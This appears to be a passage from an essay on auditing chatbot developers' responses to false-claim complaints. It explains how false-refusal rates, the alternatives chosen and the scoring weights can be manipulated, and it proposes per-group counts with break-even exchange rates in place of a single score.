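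A developer could make the losses it causes look small by choosing harmless prompts that its model rarely refuses. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 30 per cent of questions about medicines and none about cookery. A test with 100 questions about medicines and 900 about cookery gives a false refusal rate of 3 per cent. An equal split gives 15 per cent. Both figures are correct for their test, but neither measures how often the chatbot will refuse to help a patient. An outside auditor could prevent this by drawing the questions at random from requests on the affected subject. The auditor should also replace the questions regularly, since a developer could train its model to answer a familiar set.

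The choice of alternatives is easier to manipulate and harder to notice. In the surgeon's case, a developer that preferred to block the name could compare blocking only with withdrawing the chatbot, and report that it had preserved nearly 800,000 correct answers for users. The comparison would be accurate but irrelevant, because a correction was available.

A developer could also use third parties' losses as an excuse to reject a valid complaint. It could tell the surgeon that blocking her name would deprive users of 2,600 correct answers, and leave the false claim in place. OpenAI's appeal to the public's right to be informed, in reply to Max Schrems, raised the same problem. The losses are a good reason not to block her name, but they don't justify leaving the claim in place if it could be corrected without losing any correct answers. A developer that cites such losses should have to show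 that it tested narrower fixes and publish the results. The law may also require it to correct the claim whatever the score.

Complainants can exaggerate too. A politician might call a true report false and ask for a block, so an evaluator has to check the disputed statement before counting any benefit from removing it. Supporters or opponents of a block could also send thousands of automated questions to change how many people appear to be affected. Counting accounts instead of requests would make this harder, though not impossible.

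A developer could also choose its weights after seeing the results to justify the response it prefers. In the surgeon's case, it could justify any of the three responses other than doing nothing and withdrawal, because each scores best under one of the three sets of weights. Fixing the weights in advance would help only if the developer used the same ones for the next complaint.

### A short report instead of a score

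A short report could give separate counts for each group and also show what each broader fix adds to the next narrower one. The main comparison for the surgeon would look like this.

| Step to a broader fix | Further wrong answers avoided | Further correct answers lost | Break-even exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no change to correcting the claim | 160 | None (160 gained) | None needed |
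| From correcting to blocking the claim | 40 | 370 | 9.25 |
| From blocking the claim to blocking the name | 30 | 2,390 | About 80 |

Readers could reasonably disagree about whether avoiding one more wrong answer is worth losing 9.25 correct ones, and still agree that losing 80 is too many. The single scores don't show this difference, because under equal weights blocking the name scores 3,090 points and looks only slightly worse than the other two.

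The report would also need to give a range for the uncertain inputs. If the correction left between 20 and 60 false answers instead of 40, it would avoid between 140 and 180. Blocking the claim instead would then avoid between 20 and 60 more wrong answers and lose between 350 and 390 more correct ones, so the break-even rate could be from about 6 to 20 correct answers lost per wrong answer avoided. A developer that would accept losing 30 correct answers to avoid one false accusation could block the claim without further testing, but one that would accept losing only 10 should measure the correction more carefully first.

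Break-even rates can also mislead, because they treat all wrong answers as equally bad. Withdrawing the chatbot protects the surgeon no better than blocking the name does, and almost all the further errors it avoids are ordinary mistakes about other subjects. Yet moving from blocking to withdrawal gives a rate of 16, which looks better than 80. The report should therefore count repetitions of the disputed claim separately from other errors.

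A single score is still useful for routine work. A developer with 10,000 complaints a month cannot convene a panel for each one, but it could use a score with fixed weights to find the cases where a proposed block would remove many correct answers, and to track whether the same classifier is improving from month to month. Both uses depend more on keeping the weights consistent than on getting them exactly right. When a complainant or a user disputes a decision, the counts are more useful than the score, because each side can see which number it disagrees with.
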